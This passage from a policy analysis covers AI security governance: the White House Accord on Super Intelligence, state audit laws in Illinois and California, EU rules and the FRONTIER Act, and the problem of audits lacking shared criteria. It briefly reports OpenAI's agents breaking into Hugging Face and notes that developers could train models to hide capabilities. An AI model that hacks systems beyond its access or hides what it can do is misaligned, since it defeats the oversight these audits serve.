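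Companies had seen a draft and sent back changes. But a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they have had to rely largely on memory of the final document, because they weren't allowed to scan or photograph it at the August meeting. The final version had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

Keeping a test of hacking abilities secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide what it can do. That doesn't justify keeping the definitions and procedures secret too. In 2013, by contrast, NIST posted every formal comment on its preliminary framework. A text can serve as a baseline only if companies can keep a copy, because otherwise customers can't put it in a contract and outside auditors can't check a company against it.

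Developers may also be under more pressure to cooperate with the framework than the word "voluntary" suggests. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Developers would presumably consider that when deciding whether to cooperate.

### The White House Accord

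The next step was public. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the short text. Each company committed to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
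2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are working and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The last part of the first layer responds to real incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. But the four layers don't mention poisoned training data or theft of weights, so a company could keep every promise in the Accord and still leave its weights where any employee could copy them.

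The other three layers check the first, so their value depends on how well the first is defined. The Accord calls for "robust" controls without specifying them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Instead, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

A company that breaks its promise to the other signatories faces no legal consequences. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that turning the four layers into law may make sense as the technology develops.

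The administration added dates on December 3, after its AI task force met with the companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls". It will also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

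The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they finish the standards the auditors need. This could be useful if the auditors point out untestable wording. But an auditor who helps write a company's standards and then assesses the company against them is partly reviewing its own work.

The announced wording also leaves open whether the companies will write one set of standards or six. Six private sets would change little for customers, but a single published set would be the closest thing yet to an agreed baseline for leading developers. The task force, which Trump announced on October 4, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February, so it could still press the companies to agree on a single set.

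### What an auditor can conclude without agreed criteria

An audit compares something with criteria. Accountants' professional standards require those criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. Without shared criteria for AI security, an auditor can still check a company against its own policy, or run a specified test and report the result without giving an overall opinion.

Auditing a company against its own policy can favor weak policies. Suppose Company A requires two people to approve every copy of its model weights, and Company B requires "appropriate approval". Each makes 400 copies in a year. At A, the auditor finds three copies that only one person approved, and reports three exceptions. At B, one manager approved all 400, so the auditor reports none. A customer comparing the two reports would probably choose B, the less secure company.

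Even a precise policy leaves open how many exceptions are too many. If 20 of the 400 copies had no approval, an auditor checking a random 25 would have about a 27% chance of missing all of them. For a control like this, the auditor should compare the complete log of copies with the complete log of approvals, which a program can do in seconds. Someone still has to decide whether one missing approval matters, because it could be a clerical error or the theft.

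Auditors can avoid much of this by reporting the result of a specified test. At each company, the auditor logs in as a single administrator, tries 20 times to copy the weights, and reports how many attempts succeeded. Customers can compare the results even though the companies' policies differ, as long as both auditors ran the same test. A group of auditors could publish such tests now, without waiting for agreement on a whole framework.

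Audit firms have noticed that the Accord lacks criteria for auditors. In the Fortune piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. An assessor could also agree to leave the major risks out of an assessment, and customers might mistake the favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

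Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. If companies had to hire accredited assessors, Schellman would have more customers and fewer competitors, which is a good reason to question that remedy. But the problem is real, because a group with the opposite interest has made a similar complaint. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed mandatory audits in Illinois because auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

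On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) explains that the duty starts on January 1, 2028, and applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. An auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. The developer publishes a redacted version of the report.

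Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent, but not how well a developer should protect its weights. The law requires developers to protect unreleased weights, but without a baseline the auditor will have to decide how much protection is enough, or accept the developer's view.

### California regulates the auditors first

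California has started with the question Desai raised. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that set rules for AI auditors but don't require any company to hire one.

AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they assess compliance with California's AI laws. They may not audit a company if a financial or business interest would likely impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. An auditor hired under the Accord to help write a company's standards could break the second rule by later auditing those standards under state law. Each report must state what the auditor examined, what it found and what its limitations were. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives January 1, 2029, as the date when unregistered audits become illegal, though the state will open its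 registry in 2027.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. They may accept payment from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. This stops a company from directly paying for a favorable report, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

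The law could also help produce the missing criteria. It requires a state agency to convene working groups to identify standards, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Someone who had drafted a complete baseline could bring it to those groups. The agency may welcome it, because the law also requires the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Newsom has ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027.

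SB 813 offers much weaker protection than Ohio's safe harbor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a judge could give it a lot of weight or hardly any. That protection is sensible while the standards are untested, and California could strengthen it once there is evidence that companies with good audits cause less harm.

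### What European and Californian law require now

The EU has gone further than the United States in making AI security a legal duty. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, providers must address attacks such as data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to mislead a model. An auditor could check that a provider had considered each of these attacks, but couldn't tell from the word "appropriate" how much protection is enough.

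Harmonized standards are supposed to fill this in. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one can presume it complies with the matching part of the law, which is a much stronger incentive than a voluntary profile offers. But the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Following ETSI's AI security standard doesn't by itself give a company the presumption of compliance.

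The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and can show that they do by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code's security chapter, each developer states which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The chapter also lists measures, such as strong encryption of stored model weights and a register of every place where the company stores them. A developer may use other measures that achieve the same goal.

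California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and its approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. If an agreed baseline existed, developers would have to address it in their frameworks. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could describe weak protection and still comply.

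| | Who must comply | Security duty | Could an auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Resist attacks, including poisoning, to an "appropriate" level | Only in part until the standards are ready |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Name the attackers to stop, and adopt listed or equivalent measures | Partly, for measures such as the register |
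| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security | Only against the company's own promises |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, with audits from January 2028 | Protect unreleased weights, and have an annual audit | Yes, but without shared criteria |

The EU code is the most useful of these for writing a baseline because it names attackers and specifies measures. But it lets each company decide how capable an attacker to plan for, so two developers could both follow it while one prepares for criminals and the other for a foreign intelligence service.

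None of these laws applies to a typical company that uses an agent to answer its email. Such a company is more likely to face a baseline requirement from its insurer, its customers or the contract for the model it rents. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that even the Illinois law will change vendor contracts, as customers ask suppliers for the new documents.

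### Why agreement is hard to reach

Several standards bodies already have a stake in the outcome. A company that paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will want it to count, and so will the firm that issued it. SB 813 directs California to accept reports prepared for similar requirements, where practicable. This will spare companies repeat audits but also reduce the pressure on them to agree on one standard.

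Secrecy is another obstacle. Developers may help attackers by publishing their defenses, or help plaintiffs by admitting to a break-in. Much of this secrecy is unnecessary in a baseline. The requirement that two people approve each copy of the weights can be public, while their names and the servers' location stay private. Controls such as data filters are harder because their details need to stay secret. For those, a baseline could publish the test procedure and leave the samples with the auditor.

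Few people have defended a leading model against a serious attack, and most of them work for the companies the baseline would bind. The evidence behind the early CIS Controls came from a much wider group. Only a handful of models have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though analysts cited in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

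Developers may also be reluctant to share what they know. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued some AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A public meeting run by NIST or a state agency, with customers and critics present, would look less like collusion than a private meeting of six competitors would.

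NIST would be the natural convener, but it has limited staff for this work, as the delays to its overlays suggest. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests advanced American and foreign models and, according to the House Science Committee (2026), is the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research. Congress has never authorized the center. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June draft bill that would do so and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. A small part of that would pay for a permanent team of drafters.

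Models also change faster than committees work. An annual audit might cover a model that the company replaces two months later. The obvious remedy is to audit things more often if they change quickly. An auditor could inspect the doors and the approval system for model weights once a year, while agents get the quarterly tests that AIUC-1 includes. California is considering a more intrusive approach, and Newsom asked experts to study whether verification organizations could work inside frontier companies. An auditor on site could test each new model promptly, but might also start to adopt the developer's point of view.

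### Would binding rules bring agreement or freeze weak controls?

Supporters of binding rules can cite the governance framework that OpenAI released on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. It was designed to match the laws of Illinois, California and New York, which lawmakers estimate represent about 40% of the US AI market. A large developer has little reason to write a different policy for each state, so even overlapping laws can push companies toward the same document.

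The laws make companies' paperwork more alike, but agreement on security controls is harder to get. A company's framework can cover every subject the laws require, such as weight security and incident response, without adopting the same controls as its competitors. To force agreement on controls, a law would need to set a minimum or appoint someone to set it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make a security baseline binding. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which must include cybersecurity for model weights, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Large developers would need an annual audit, and the biggest would also need continuous assessment by a licensed verification organization. Fines could reach $1 million per violation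 per day.

A deadline like this could get companies to participate, as the 2013 executive order did for NIST. But there are far fewer established practices to collect for training data than NIST had, and an official with 180 days might fill the gap with vague wording such as "appropriate measures".

The bill's standard for verifiers is even less precise. They would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could disagree completely about this for the same model. An auditor could give a definite answer to a much narrower question, such as whether one administrator acting alone can copy the model's weights.

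Opponents of detailed rules worry that a law would lock in the wrong controls. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He prefers competing verifiers who can improve their methods and are accountable for results. Competition might improve the tests, but it might also reward the verifier with the easiest tests, since developers choose and pay their verifiers. The bill's sponsors seem to share this concern, because they want Congress's auditors to report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

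The danger of freezing a baseline is greatest where a federal law stops states from adding requirements. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws. If the federal minimum were weak, Illinois or California couldn't add to it, and Congress might take years to revisit it. But companies would have only one minimum to meet, which is what supporters of a common baseline want.

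An AI law could reduce this danger by following Ohio's, which names frameworks, lets their owners revise them, and gives companies a year to adopt the new version. The AI law could perhaps set a shorter period for agents, and require only the controls that auditors can already test. Legislators may hesitate to let an outside body change what their law requires, especially a private one such as CIS. They could keep some control by letting a regulator reject a new version within a few months, and by removing any framework whose owner stops revising it.
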